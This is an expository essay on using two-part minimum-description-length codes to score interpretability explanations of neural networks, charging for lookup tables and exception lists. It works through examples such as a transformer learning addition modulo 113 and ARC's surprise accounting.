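# Charging for case-specific information in two-part codes: lookup tables, exception lists and memorized residuals

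## Two-part codes and the scoring of explanations by length

A two-part code is a message that first states a hypothesis and then uses it to state the data. Statisticians can choose between hypotheses by preferring the one with the shortest complete message, measured in bits. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs, have adopted the same measure for explanations of a network. The main difficulty is counting the complete message. An explanation looks shorter than it is when the scorer leaves out bits that a reader would need, usually bits about particular cases.

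The past tense of English verbs shows why the length of an explanation should include its list of exceptions. "Add -ed" is a very short rule that works for most verbs, but it fails for *go*, *sing*, *take* and many others, so anyone who wants all the right forms also needs a list containing *went*, *sang*, *took* and the rest. A rival rule, "the past tense is always *walked*, except for the verbs on the list," is about as short and also gets every verb right with its list, but that list must contain nearly every verb in the language. A scorer who counts only the rules would rate the two explanations about equally.

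Each verb here is a case, one item for the explanation to cover. An exception list records which cases break a rule and what happens in them. A lookup table stores the answer to every case separately, as the *walked* explanation in effect does. Both contain case-specific information, meaning bits that describe particular cases and that no rule in the explanation predicts. An accurate account of English needs some of these bits because the language has irregular verbs, but they should be counted in the explanation's total length.

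### Code length

A code assigns a string of 0s and 1s to every message that a sender might want to transmit. Grünwald (2004), in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, gives a three-letter example in which *a* is 0, *b* is 10 and *c* is 11. A receiver can split any sequence of these strings in only one way, so 01011 must be *abc*. If *c* were 01 instead, 010 could be either *ab* or *ca*. The sender would then need commas between the strings, and a comma is a third symbol that a count of 0s and 1s leaves out. The theory therefore uses prefix codes, in which no codeword is the beginning of another.

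Short codewords are in limited supply. If $L(x)$ is the length of the codeword for $x$, every prefix code obeys the Kraft inequality, $\sum_x 2^{-L(x)} \le 1$. Probabilities obey the same kind of limit, because they cannot add up to more than one, and this lets one translate between the two:

$$L(x) = -\log_2 P(x)$$

An outcome with probability 1/2 takes one bit to encode, an outcome with probability 1/1,024 takes ten, and naming one of $M$ equally likely options takes $\log_2 M$ bits. These lengths are often fractional, but a sender can encode a long sequence as a single item, so that rounding adds at most one bit to the total. Scoring uses only the lengths, so nobody has to construct the codewords.

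A description also has to let the receiver rebuild the data without further help. Grünwald (2007), in *The Minimum Description Length Principle*, considers a sequence of 10,000 bits with exactly four times as many 0s as 1s. A vast number of sequences have that proportion, so stating it does not count as a description of this one. The sender can complete the description by putting all the sequences with that proportion in order and adding the position of the right one, which takes about 7,213 bits. The complete description is shorter than the 10,000 bits of the raw sequence, but much longer than the statement of the proportion alone.

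Sender and receiver must also agree on the code before either sees the data. Otherwise the sender could declare afterwards that the single digit 1 stands for the observed sequence, and claim a message length of one bit. With a code chosen in advance, at most a fraction $2^{-k}$ of all sequences of a given length can shrink by more than $k$ bits. For tosses of a fair coin, the chance of shrinking the sequence by more than 20 bits is below one in a million, so a large reduction is good evidence of a pattern.

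### The two-part sum

The two-part code applies this to a hypothesis $H$ and data $D$ together:

$$L(H) + L(D \mid H)$$

The first term, the model bits, is the length of the code that states the hypothesis. The second, the data bits, is the length of what the receiver still needs to recover the data once the hypothesis is known. When the hypothesis assigns probabilities to the data, the second term is $-\log_2 P(D \mid H)$, so good predictions make it small. Two explanations can be compared fairly only by their total length, the sum of both terms. Roos points out in *Minimum Description Length Principle* that this comparison is possible because the model and the data are measured in the same unit.

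Curve fitting shows the trade-off between the two terms. A straight line through $n$ points takes few bits to state but leaves many errors to correct. A polynomial of degree $n-1$ can pass exactly through all the points, but it has $n$ coefficients and so amounts to the data in another notation. The total is usually smallest for a polynomial of intermediate degree. The first requirement is that every bit belongs to one of the code's two parts; where the boundary between them should fall is a separate question.

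It helps to imagine an actual sender and an actual receiver. The sender has seen the data and the receiver has not. Whatever both have before the message is shared knowledge, and it is free. The sender pays for everything else. Wallace and Boulton (1968), in *An information measure for classification*, drew up such an account for the problem of sorting objects into classes. They took as shared knowledge the number of objects, the number of measurements on each and the type of each measurement. The message then had five components:

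- the number of classes
- a dictionary of class names
- a description of how the measurements are distributed in each class
- the class of each object
- the measurements of each object, in the code for its class

The message includes the dictionary because common classes get short names, and a receiver who does not know which classes are common cannot interpret the names. The class descriptions matter even more, because including them gives the total length a minimum. Without them, Wallace and Boulton noted, the length keeps falling as the number of classes grows, so it cannot be used to choose that number. They tested the measure on 217 seal skulls from six species, with about 30 measurements each. Their program found seven classes that corresponded fairly closely to the male and female groups of the species, though it had no information about sex. It could not separate two of the species,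 whose skulls are also hard to tell apart by eye.

The same paper criticizes a rival measure, published two years earlier by Lance and Williams, for leaving out the message length needed to state each object's class and to specify the codes. Researchers have therefore checked scores for such omissions since the method began. A year later, Boulton and Wallace (1969), in *The information content of a multistate distribution*, compared two formulas for the information in a population that gave different answers. The formulas differed in how much the receiver had to know beforehand. Once Boulton and Wallace added terms for that prior knowledge, the two essentially agreed.

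### A short history of minimum description length

In *A Brief History of MML*, Wallace (2003) traces his interest in the subject to a physics seminar he attended as a student. By his account, a group had found that the intensity of certain cosmic rays varied with the Earth's orientation to the stars, at a significance level of 1%. But the fit depended on placing the peak in a particular window of about two hours, and a peak in any of the day's other eleven windows would have excited the group just as much. Allowing for all twelve windows raises the probability of such a coincidence from one in a hundred to about one in eight. A 1% coincidence corresponds to about 6.6 bits, and specifying one of twelve windows uses about 3.6 of them. The effect disappeared over the following year.

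Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 to describe data by computer programs that print them, and the length of the shortest such program is now called Kolmogorov complexity. This length is hard to use in practice because no procedure can compute it in general, and a change of programming language shifts it by a constant that can dominate the result for a small data set. *Modeling by Shortest Data Description* (Rissanen, 1978) used more restricted codes, whose lengths can be calculated. It proposed choosing the model of a time series that minimizes the number of digits needed to write the series down, and it introduced the name "minimum description length", or MDL. In the best-known approximation of MDL, a model with $k$ adjustable numbers, fitted to $n$ observations, uses about $\frac{k}{2}\log_2 n$ bits to encode those numbers, because finer precision would add more bits than it saves.

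In *A General Objective for Inductive Inference*, Wallace and Georgeff (1983) defined an explanation as a two-part message that states a theory, then encodes the data using that theory, and is shorter than the data themselves. One of their examples is a string of letters that takes 66 bits to write out plainly. The task is to find a simple machine, with some number of internal states, that could have generated it. Brian Gaines had earlier found that machines with more states fitted the string better, but he had no formal way to decide how many states to allow. The seven-state machine gives the shortest encoding of the data, but the four-state machine gives the shortest total message once the description of the machine is included. The total for the seven-state machine is more than 66 bits, so it does not count as an explanation under this definition.

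The weak point of the method is $L(H)$, the length of the hypothesis. The same hypothesis can be long in one code and short in another, and Grünwald warns that the procedure is therefore "in danger of becoming arbitrary". In the notebook entry *The Minimum Description Length Principle (MDL)*, Cosma Shalizi gives the choice of a coding scheme for models as one reason for not being altogether convinced by MDL. Later versions of the theory mostly avoid the problem by not stating a hypothesis at all. A prequential code, for instance, sends the cases one after another and encodes each using a model fitted only to the cases already sent. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) recommends this code for studying how neural networks learn from further training, where nobody knows how to turn a count of parameters into a sensible complexity. It is less useful for explaining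 a network, because the reader wants the hypothesis itself, so its length still has to be counted.

### What an explanation of a network has to rebuild

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, apply almost the same sum to neural networks, with the network's behaviour as the data and the interpretation as the hypothesis. The first term becomes the complexity of the interpretation, and the second the information needed to correct it until it matches what the network does. Because the network is fully available for inspection, they prefer to fix a tolerance for error and look for the least complex interpretation within it, instead of minimizing the sum. This is workable, but errors below the tolerance then add nothing to the score, and two interpretations with different tolerances are no longer on the same scale.

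"Behaviour" can mean the network's outputs, its activations or its weights, and the length of the explanation depends on which is meant. If the receiver has to rebuild only the outputs, any explanation that gives the right answers will do, even if the network works differently inside. The activations are the numbers that the network computes on the way from input to output. They differ from one input to the next, so there are far more of them to account for. The weights are the fixed numbers that training has set, and together with the architecture they determine everything else. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split the weights of a small language model, with 67 million parameters, into simple pieces, and look for a split in which each input needs only a few. The open question appears as a heading in their discussion: "Interpretability demands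 Minimum Description Length, but of what kind of description?"

Researchers score explanations by length as well as accuracy because a copy of a network's weights reproduces the network perfectly but explains nothing. Scoring by length penalizes such copies. Long data rarely compress by luck, so a short and complete description is also evidence of real structure in the network. Because length is a number, researchers can use it to compare explanations and search for better ones automatically. A short explanation can still be false. Grünwald defends the preference for simple hypotheses as a strategy for learning from limited data, and rejects the interpretation that simple hypotheses are more likely to be right. Length in bits also measures ease of understanding only roughly. Gauderis and colleagues accept that how complex an explanation is for a person depends on that person's goals and prior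 knowledge.

### The running example: addition modulo 113

A numerical example requires a network whose task has unambiguous right answers. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to add modulo 113. The input is two whole numbers from 0 to 112. The correct answer is their sum, minus 113 if the sum is 113 or more. So 50 and 40 give 90, while 100 and 50 give 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs, and each pair, together with the network's answer, is one case.

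The example suits the subject because the network goes from storing answers to computing them. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the pairs. It soon answered all of those correctly but did badly on the rest. Its accuracy on the unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100% only after around 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. The change inside the network was more gradual. The network first memorized the training answers, then built a general mechanism alongside them, and finally shed the memorized answers.

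In its general mechanism, the network turns each number into rotations around a circle, combines the rotations for the two numbers, and reads the answer off the result. The main network does this at five frequencies. Removing those five reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others improved it slightly. Modular addition is still a standard test case. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes the algorithm as fully reverse-engineered, and *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) uses the same modulus, with about 3,830 pairs for training and 8,939 for testing.

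The rule in words explains the network's outputs but can't show whether it uses rotations, because networks that give the same answers can work differently inside. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that changing the training settings led to different circuits for the same task. If a network gets every pair right, a lookup table with 12,769 entries and no arithmetic also describes its outputs exactly as accurately as the rule does.

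## Deciding what has to be charged, and to which part

The lookup table and the rule for addition modulo 113 are equally accurate, so only their lengths can distinguish them. Those lengths depend on what the receiver has to recover and what the receiver already has. A scorer who doesn't specify both can make the table look as short as the rule, or shorter.

### Drawing up the account

The scorer first chooses which data the receiver must recover. For the addition network, this might be the answers alone. Each answer is one of 113 numbers and takes $\log_2 113 \approx 6.82$ bits to write out, so all 12,769 answers take 87,087 bits. The data might instead be the scores the network computes for all 113 possible answers before picking the highest. At 8 bits per score, each input pair takes 904 bits and the full set takes about 11.5 million. An explanation that gives every answer correctly may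 still predict the scores badly, and would then need a long list of corrections for the receiver to recover them.

The 8 bits reflect a tolerance for error, which the scorer also has to choose. Halving the tolerance adds one bit for each score that no rule predicts.

Next the scorer writes down the shared knowledge. For the addition network this would normally include the list of possible pairs, the range of the answers and some notation for stating rules. The shared knowledge has to be the same for every explanation in the comparison, and the scorer has to fix both it and the code before looking at the data. *Minimum description length revisited* points out that when the code is fixed in advance, a good fit to some data sets implies a worse fit to others. A sender who picks the code after seeing the data avoids this trade-off. With lookup tables the sender can avoid it completely, because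 each of the $113^{12{,}769}$ possible sets of answers has a table that gives it probability one. These probabilities add up to $113^{12{,}769}$. Dividing each by that sum restores a proper code but adds the sum's logarithm to the message, which is 87,087 bits, exactly the length of the table.

The scorer then charges for everything that the sender chose after seeing the data, whether the sender calls it a parameter, a threshold or a selection of cases. For example, an account of the addition network in terms of rotations has to name the frequencies. With this modulus there are 56 distinct frequencies and the network mainly uses five, so naming them takes $\log_2 \binom{56}{5} \approx 22$ bits. If a theory had predicted those five in advance, there would be no charge for them. An analyst who tries 1,000 thresholds and reports the best one needs about ten bits to specify it, just as the physicists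 in Wallace's story needed 3.6 bits to specify their two-hour window.

A practical check is to imagine the receiver rebuilding the data from only the message and the shared knowledge. Any other information the receiver would need has been left out of the code length.

### The same table in either part

If the scorer uses the complete lookup table as the hypothesis, $L(H)$ is 87,087 bits and $L(D \mid H)$ is zero, because nothing remains to correct. The scorer can instead use an almost empty hypothesis, "every answer is a number from 0 to 112", and put the same 87,087 bits in the second part, or put half the table in each part. The totals differ by at most the few bits needed to mark where one part ends and the other begins.

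Any score that reports only one part of the code is therefore easy to push to its best possible value. Accuracy and reconstruction error roughly measure the data bits, so storing a lookup table in the hypothesis makes them perfect. An empty hypothesis minimizes the number of rules or components, which roughly measures the model bits.

A general rule can also move from the model part to the data part. If the hypothesis is "the answers are the output of some program in this language", the data part has to specify the program, including its rule for addition. So the name of a part isn't a reliable guide to whether it contains a general rule or descriptions of particular cases.

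### The growth test

A better way to recognize case-specific information is to double the number of cases, recalculate the account and see which entries have grown. The addition network has only 12,769 possible pairs, so the comparison has to start with half of them. Suppose the rule, stated in words, takes 300 bits in the chosen notation. Some possible entries compare as follows:

| Entry | Bits for 6,384 pairs | Bits for 12,769 pairs |
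|---|---|---|
| Rule in words | 300 | 300 |
| Five frequencies, chosen once | 22 | 22 |
| Five frequencies, chosen anew for each pair | 139,587 | 279,195 |
| Lookup table | 43,540 | 87,087 |

If an explanation chose five frequencies anew for each pair, specifying the choices alone would take more than three times as many bits as the table, even though the explanation would look economical because it mentions only five components at a time. Analysts who treat these choices as a fixed overhead make an error that grows with each case they add.

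Entries whose length doesn't grow with the number of cases still belong in the total, but their share per case shrinks as cases are added. A dictionary of a million bits that saves two bits on each case shortens the total only after 500,000 cases. With fewer cases, leaving it out can reverse a ranking. This matters for sparse autoencoders (networks trained to rebuild another network's activations from a few active entries of a large dictionary), because some of their scores omit the dictionary. Fitted numbers usually take $\frac{1}{2}\log_2 n$ bits each, where $n$ is the number of cases, so a thousand of them add 500 bits each time $n$ doubles.

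Growth does not prove that an entry is memorized, although the entry stays in the account either way. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, measure how much structure an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. They find that the structural part typically grows with the size of the data set, because more data allow the observer to identify more intricate patterns. The scorer should therefore refit the explanation after doubling the number of cases and check how fast the entry grows, as well as whether it grows. A lookup table for the addition network adds 6.82 bits for every new pair, however many pairs it already contains. A growing set of real rules should add fewer and fewer bits per case, because each new rule covers many cases.

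### Kolmogorov's structure function

Once the total is complete, one might still want to know how much of it is rule and how much is detail about particular cases. Andrei Kolmogorov proposed a way to find out in the early 1970s, but little of it survives in his own words. According to *Kolmogorov's Last Discovery?* (Semenov, Shen and Vereshchagin, 2023), the only first-hand evidence of what he said at a 1973 conference in Tallinn is a photograph of him at the blackboard, though a short abstract of a talk in Moscow the following year describes the same idea.

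In this approach a model is a finite set $S$ of strings that includes the observed string $x$. Stating the set takes $K(S)$ bits, the length of the shortest program that lists its members. Picking out $x$ takes another $\log_2 |S|$ bits, enough to give its position in the list. The structure function shows how few data bits can remain when the sender may spend at most $\alpha$ bits on the model:

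$$h_x(\alpha) = \min_S \{\log_2 |S| : x \in S,\ K(S) \le \alpha\}$$

For example, *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) describes strings in which every odd position is 0 and the even positions look random. It then considers one with twice as many 1s as 0s in the even positions. Suppose such a string has 10,000 digits and no further regularity, the receiver knows its length, and stating that every odd position is 0 takes 30 bits. Stating the number of 1s in the even positions takes another 12 bits, since it could be anything from 0 to 5,000.

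| Model | Model bits | Data bits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All strings of 10,000 digits | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Odd positions are 0 | 30 | 5,000 | 5,030 |
| Odd positions are 0, with 3,333 1s in the even positions | 42 | 4,585 | 4,627 |
| The same, cut into $2^{2{,}000}$ equal blocks, with the right block named | 2,042 | 2,585 | 4,627 |
| The string itself | 4,627 | 0 | 4,627 |

The first 42 model bits save 5,415 data bits. After that, each extra model bit saves only one data bit, so the total stays the same. Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues (2013), in *Sophistication vs Logical Depth*, use the same division into blocks to show that any model of $i$ bits that leaves $j$ data bits can be replaced by one of $i+k$ bits that leaves $j-k$, apart from small terms. This result extends the movement of a table from one part to the other to every kind of data.

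A model is sufficient if its total code length is as short as the shortest single program for the string. The models in the last three rows are all sufficient. In the limiting case, the model is the string itself, a full table that leaves nothing more to specify, which Semenov and his co-authors describe as "too specific". The smallest sufficient model is the minimal sufficient statistic, here the 42-bit model. According to Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, it contains all the meaningful information in the data, and the extra bits in larger sufficient models encode noise.

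Their main theorem gives a reason to look for short totals. For any limit on the model bits, the model with the shortest total also makes the data as typical as possible, up to terms that grow only with the logarithm of the string's length. A string is typical of a set if no simple property distinguishes it from most of the other members. The example string is not typical of the set in the second row, because most strings in that set have about equal numbers of 0s and 1s in their even positions. That row's total exceeds the best total by 403 bits, which is a sign of the pattern its model misses.

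The minimal sufficient statistic is appealing for explaining a network because it would put the general mechanism in the model and the memorized cases in the data part, without anyone having to separate them by hand.

### Whether the split has a right answer

Gács, Tromp and Vitányi acknowledge in *Algorithmic Statistics* that there are usually many ways to divide information into a meaningful and a random part. In a painting, the relevant information may be the image, the brush strokes or some finer detail, depending on what interests the viewer. The minimal sufficient statistic was meant to force one sensible division by a mathematical condition, but this condition depends on small differences in length.

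The usual measure of the rule part is sophistication, which Moshe Koppel introduced in the 1980s. It is the size of the smallest model whose two-part code is within a fixed slack of the length of the shortest description. The definition needs slack because program lengths are only meaningful up to a constant. Antunes and his co-authors proved that for infinitely many strings, a slight increase in the slack lowers the sophistication by at least three quarters of the string's length. For a string of a million bits, that would move at least 750,000 bits from "structure" to "noise". They conclude that a string's sophistication is a function of the slack and cannot be a single number.

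In *The problem of Sophistication*, Bloem, de Rooij and Adriaans raise a more basic objection about the choice of universal machine, which is in effect a programming language together with a computer that can run any program in it. Changing the machine changes the total code length by at most a constant, but no such limit applies to how that length is split between the two parts, and the split can assign too much to either one.

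Moving information from the model part to the data part can leave the model part nearly empty. The model can be the universal machine itself, which takes the whole program for the data as input, so even elaborate structure is counted as data bits. Most definitions try to prevent this by allowing only models that finish on every input. Bloem and his co-authors get around this restriction with a machine that simulates any program but stops after an extremely large number of steps. It finishes on every input, and it can still run every program that anyone could hope to run.

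The choice of universal machine can also push all the information into the model. Some machines add a constant penalty to every model except those that contain only the string itself. In the table above, three models tie at 4,627 bits. If a language charges 50 extra bits for any set with more than one member, and the slack is 20 bits, the only remaining candidate is the set containing just the string. Sophistication then jumps from 42 to 4,627 bits, while the total stays at 4,627. Such a language is contrived, but a property of the data should not depend on whether someone has chosen it. *Two problems for sophistication* (2015), the article that *The problem of Sophistication* accompanies, concludes that sophistication may be impossible to measure objectively.

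*On Kolmogorov Structure Functions* (Epstein, 2024) reaches a related result without choosing a strange machine. If any set can be a model, then a very small model is already sufficient for almost every string. The exceptions contain a lot of information about which computer programs eventually stop, and Epstein argues from a postulate of Leonid Levin's that nobody will find such strings in the physical world. This does little harm in the noisy example, whose regularities take few bits to state. But a large body of English text would also get a tiny model, and its grammar and vocabulary would be encoded in the data part. Epstein concludes that separating model from noise requires "substantial limitations on the group of models under consideration" and on how the sender may encode them.

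Despite the objections, the total is still meaningful up to a constant that depends on the language. The split is also meaningful once the scorer has declared a class of models, such as "a rule in this notation plus a list of exceptions". Surprise accounting, another scheme for scoring explanations, similarly requires the scorer to declare a reference class. Even with a declared class, the theorems about sufficient statistics do not automatically apply. Vereshchagin and Vitányi caution that ordinary statistical classes are poorer than theirs in some respects and richer in others, and they offer their results as a guideline for developing counterparts.

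Finzi and his co-authors restrict the declared class to programs that run within a time limit. They define the structural information, or epiplexity, as the length of the best such program, and the random information as the expected number of bits still needed to encode the data with it. When the class limits computation in this way, it affects the total as well as the split, so a total is incomplete unless its class is stated. For example, a secure pseudorandom generator can expand a secret seed of 256 bits into a million digits. Someone who knows the seed can send it and the generator in place of the digits. An observer without the seed, and with only a realistic amount of computing time, needs nearly a million data bits and almost no model bits.

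### Tables hidden in shared knowledge

Shared knowledge is not counted in the message length, so counting too much as shared can leave an entire lookup table out of the total. Suppose that the receiver's decoder has a built-in function $f$ that returns the addition network's answer to any pair. The message "apply $f$" might take 10 bits, compared with 300 for the rule in words. This count is correct for that decoder, but somebody had to build $f$ from the network's answers. It could have been any of $113^{12{,}769}$ functions, so specifying it takes 87,087 bits, and the total with $f$ included is 87,097 bits.

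The guarantee that code lengths in two languages differ only by a constant doesn't help here. The constant is at most the length of a translator from one language to the other, and a translator for this decoder has to include $f$, so the constant can be about as large as the data. This is an extreme case of Grünwald's warning that the guarantee means little for small samples. A decoder contains data if one different answer from the network would have required the scorer to change the decoder. A built-in operation for ordinary addition doesn't count as data, because it would be the same whatever the network did.

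Less obvious cases arise with training data. Take the addition network at the early stage when it had only memorized its roughly 3,830 training pairs. One could explain this stage by saying that the network gives the right sum for those pairs, and then listing the other 8,939 answers. If those have no pattern, the list takes about 60,966 bits. But the receiver also has to know which pairs were in the training set, and that takes

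$$\log_2 \binom{12{,}769}{3{,}830} \approx 11{,}245 \text{ bits.}$$

If the scorer puts the training set into the shared knowledge, these bits are no longer counted. That is reasonable when the question is what training on this particular set did to the network, provided that every rival explanation gets the same help, but it is unfair if the bits for a rival's own list of special pairs are still counted. If a public program made the random selection from a 32-bit seed, the sender can transmit the seed instead, which takes 32 bits rather than 11,245.

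The growth test also applies to shared knowledge. A decoder that already stores the answers for half of the pairs needs another 43,547 bits to handle all of them, while a decoder that can add needs no change.

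## Pricing a lookup table

A lookup table is easy to price when it sits in the message instead of the decoder. If a network gives one of $V$ possible answers to each of $n$ inputs, and the receiver already has the inputs in order, the table takes

$$n \log_2 V \text{ bits.}$$

For the addition network this gives the 87,087 bits calculated earlier. The competing rule took 300 bits in ordinary words, but a notation made for arithmetic can state it in 32. If the notation has 16 symbols (ten digits, the letters *a* and *b*, signs for plus, times and remainder, and an end mark), each symbol takes four bits. The sender puts each operation after the numbers it applies to and transmits eight symbols: *a*, *b*, plus, 1, 1, 3, remainder, end. The table is about 2,700 times as long as this message.

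The table is shorter than the rule when there are few enough cases. A table of 43 answers takes 293 bits, compared with 300 for the rule's wording, but a table of 44 answers is very slightly longer than the rule's wording.

Many explanations lie between the full table and the formula, because a partial regularity removes some entries and leaves the rest:

| What the sender has noticed | Answers still stored | Bits for those answers |
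|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12,769 | 87,087 |
| The order of the two numbers makes no difference | 6,441 | 43,929 |
| Each row of the table is the previous row moved along by one place | 113 | 771 |
| The formula | 0 | 0 |

Stating each regularity adds a few dozen bits in a suitable notation. The remaining entries take the same total number of bits wherever the sender puts them, including in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary or the components of a network's weights.

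The formula $n \log_2 V$ assigns the same number of bits to every answer. The sender can save about 527 bits, less than 1% of the table, by telling the receiver that each answer to the addition problem occurs exactly 113 times. When one answer is much more common than the others, giving it a short codeword saves far more.

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, call the same quantity "dataset complexity" and use it to study when networks memorize before they generalize. They train small transformers on half of the division table modulo a prime. When the prime is 113, there are 6,328 training cases. Their $V$ is 115, because they count the division and equals signs as possible outputs, so the complexity is about 43,318 bits. Leaving out the two signs, which are never correct answers, would lower it by 160 bits. When trained on random answers, their networks can store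 about 0.785 bits per parameter, so memorizing the training half should take roughly 55,000 parameters. The smallest networks that learned the task almost perfectly had slightly fewer parameters than this, which Song and Ye take as a sign that the networks had learned something more compact than the table.

Song and Ye state that $n \log_2 V$ is a worst case, calculated as if the answers were random, and that modular arithmetic may have a much shorter description. Their measure of memorization can also overstate how much a network has stored. It adds up the bits that the network's predictions save compared with uniform guessing, so a perfect network scores the full $n \log_2 V$ whether it stores the answers or computes them. They therefore estimate storage capacity from random answers, which a network can't compute and has to store.

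### When the keys cost bits too

Each entry in a lookup table has a key (the input) and a value (the answer). Song and Ye count only the bits for the values, which is correct when the receiver already has the inputs. The keys also need no bits in the complete addition table, since the receiver can go through all the pairs in a standard order.

With a partial table, the receiver also has to know which pairs it covers. Writing out both numbers for each of 3,830 pairs takes 52,243 bits, twice the 26,121 bits for their answers. Most of those bits are wasted on recording the order of the pairs, which the receiver doesn't need. Naming the set of pairs without an order takes the 11,245 bits calculated earlier for the training set, so that is the fair amount to charge for identifying them.

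Keys matter most when inputs are long. Suppose a table gives the next word after certain ten-word passages, from a vocabulary of 50,000, and the receiver does not have the passages. Without compression, each passage takes about 156 bits and its answer about 16, so a scorer who counts only the answers leaves out ten elevenths of the table. Compressing the passages well would reduce the bits needed for the keys, but not to zero.

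### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an organization that looks for mathematical explanations of neural networks, has proposed a related way to price explanations. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* measures how much of a coincidence a phenomenon remains once someone has explained it:

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}$$

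The surprise of the explanation is the number of things that have to "work out" for it to apply, or equivalently the number of its free parameters. This corresponds to the model bits. The surprise given the explanation is how unlikely the phenomenon would still be by chance, which corresponds to the data bits.

ARC's worked example is a circuit with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. An AND gate outputs TRUE when both of its inputs are TRUE, an OR gate when at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its input. The circuit has a top half and a bottom half, each with seven AND or OR gates arranged as a tree over the same eight inputs. A final gate combines the outputs of the two halves. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs.

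| Explanation | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The same, plus the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The same, plus the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, each of the 256 outputs could be TRUE or FALSE, so a lookup table needs one bit per output, or 256 bits in total.

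The simplest observation is that the final gate is an OR, which takes one bit to state because the gate could have been an AND. An OR gate with random inputs gives TRUE three quarters of the time, so each TRUE output now takes only $\log_2(4/3)$, or about 0.415, bits to encode.

The NOT gates follow a pattern across the two halves. Every gate input in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. In the first layer, exactly one member of each pair passes through a NOT gate, so the two are always opposite. In later layers, either both members pass through a NOT gate or neither does. There are 15 such pairs, and each match takes one bit. If the AND and OR gates are random, the correlation between counterparts halves at each layer, leaving −0.125 between the two inputs of the final gate. Inputs that tend to disagree are more likely to include at least one TRUE, so the probability that the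 final gate outputs TRUE rises from 0.75 to 0.78125. The pattern therefore takes 15 bits to describe and saves slightly more than 15 bits on the outputs.

In the last pattern, the bottom half has an OR gate wherever the top half has an AND gate, and vice versa. Checking the seven pairs takes seven bits. By De Morgan's laws, negating an AND gives an OR of the negated inputs, so the bottom half is now the negation of the top half. Either a statement or its negation must be true, so the output is always TRUE and no surprise remains.

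Nobody needs to search for an explanation of this circuit with lower total surprise, because its designer chose the top half at random and then copied and negated it. For other systems, ARC suggests comparing the total surprise with the amount of optimization that produced the phenomenon. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, applies this test to a trained network with ten parameters. The network takes two numbers and outputs the position of the smaller one, with about one error in 13,000. Its output depends on which of six regions of the plane the two numbers fall in. Checking the signs and sizes of the weights takes 14 bits. Checking which of two coefficients is larger takes four more bits across four of the regions, and checking that the coefficients are almost equal in the other two takes about 22. The total of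 40 bits plausibly matches the optimization that went into the network, so ARC considers the network fully understood.

This method goes through the regions one by one, much like a small lookup table. It does not scale to much deeper networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. The checks would eventually take far more bits than the weights contain, and the weights set an upper limit on the bits of optimization. ARC reports a more or less full understanding of a network with 32 parameters, but not of one with 432.

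### The choice of a reference class

One reader of the surprise-accounting proposal asked why the final OR gate counts as only one bit. That count assumes a reference class, a population of circuits from which this one might have come. The circuit does not determine the odds, so ARC's example assumes that every gate is equally likely to be an AND or an OR, and that every gate input is equally likely to have a NOT gate or lack one.

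The code lengths depend on the assumed frequency of NOT gates in the reference class. If only one gate input in four had a NOT gate, a matching pair would take about 0.68 bits and a differing pair about 1.42. The pattern of NOT gates would then take 16.07 bits instead of 15. The explanation that includes this pattern would rise to 108.24 bits, making it longer than the one that mentions only the final OR gate. The full explanation would rise from 23 to about 24 bits and remain by far the shortest. A lead of 0.08 bits is therefore meaningful only if the reference class is well justified, while a lead of 84 bits survives moderate changes to it.

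The same reader pointed out that the sender also has to specify which gate is the OR. Naming one gate out of 15 takes 3.9 bits, unless the sender and receiver agreed beforehand to start with the last gate. The full pattern doesn't need these bits because it covers every gate.

In reply, the proposal's author conceded that the choice of reference class was somewhat arbitrary and called it an obstacle to formalizing surprise accounting. ARC hoped to allow explanations that use several reference classes, perhaps even subjective ones that don't correspond to an exact probability distribution, but had not resolved the core problem. Grünwald identified the same weakness in the choice of a code for hypotheses. As with any code, the scorer should fix the class in advance, and can also report whether the ranking changes under another reasonable class.

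### What the explanation has to explain

A plain two-part code for the circuit's 256 outputs would select "always TRUE" over the 23-bit explanation, because "always TRUE" takes a few bits and leaves nothing to correct. If the hypothesis had to be a circuit, "the first input OR its negation" would also work. Both fit the outputs perfectly, but neither describes the two halves or explains why this particular circuit never gives FALSE.

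The two methods assume different shared knowledge. The plain code sends the circuit's outputs to a receiver who doesn't have the circuit. Surprise accounting explains the circuit's behavior to a receiver who already has it. The 23 bits measure how many coincidences in the circuit's construction that explanation relies on. This receiver doesn't need them to get the outputs, because running the circuit would produce them all.

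The 32-bit formula for addition modulo 113 corresponds to "always TRUE" in that it describes the network's answers but not how the network gets them. To get the method explained too, the scorer has to include the weights or activations in the phenomenon.

For most networks nobody can check every input, so the phenomenon is uncertain too. ARC suggests starting with a claim supported by sampling, such as "this behaviour occurs less than once in a million inputs", finding the explanation with the lowest total surprise, and then working out how likely the behaviour is under that explanation.

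### When a table is the best explanation

ARC says that a lookup table "is good enough" as an explanation of the behaviour of a network that has memorized facts if no other explanation has lower total surprise. An explanation of how the network generalizes may have a lower total. The same reasoning applies to a circuit that computes a cryptographic hash function, whose outputs are designed to look random. One would not expect to do better than treating those outputs as random.

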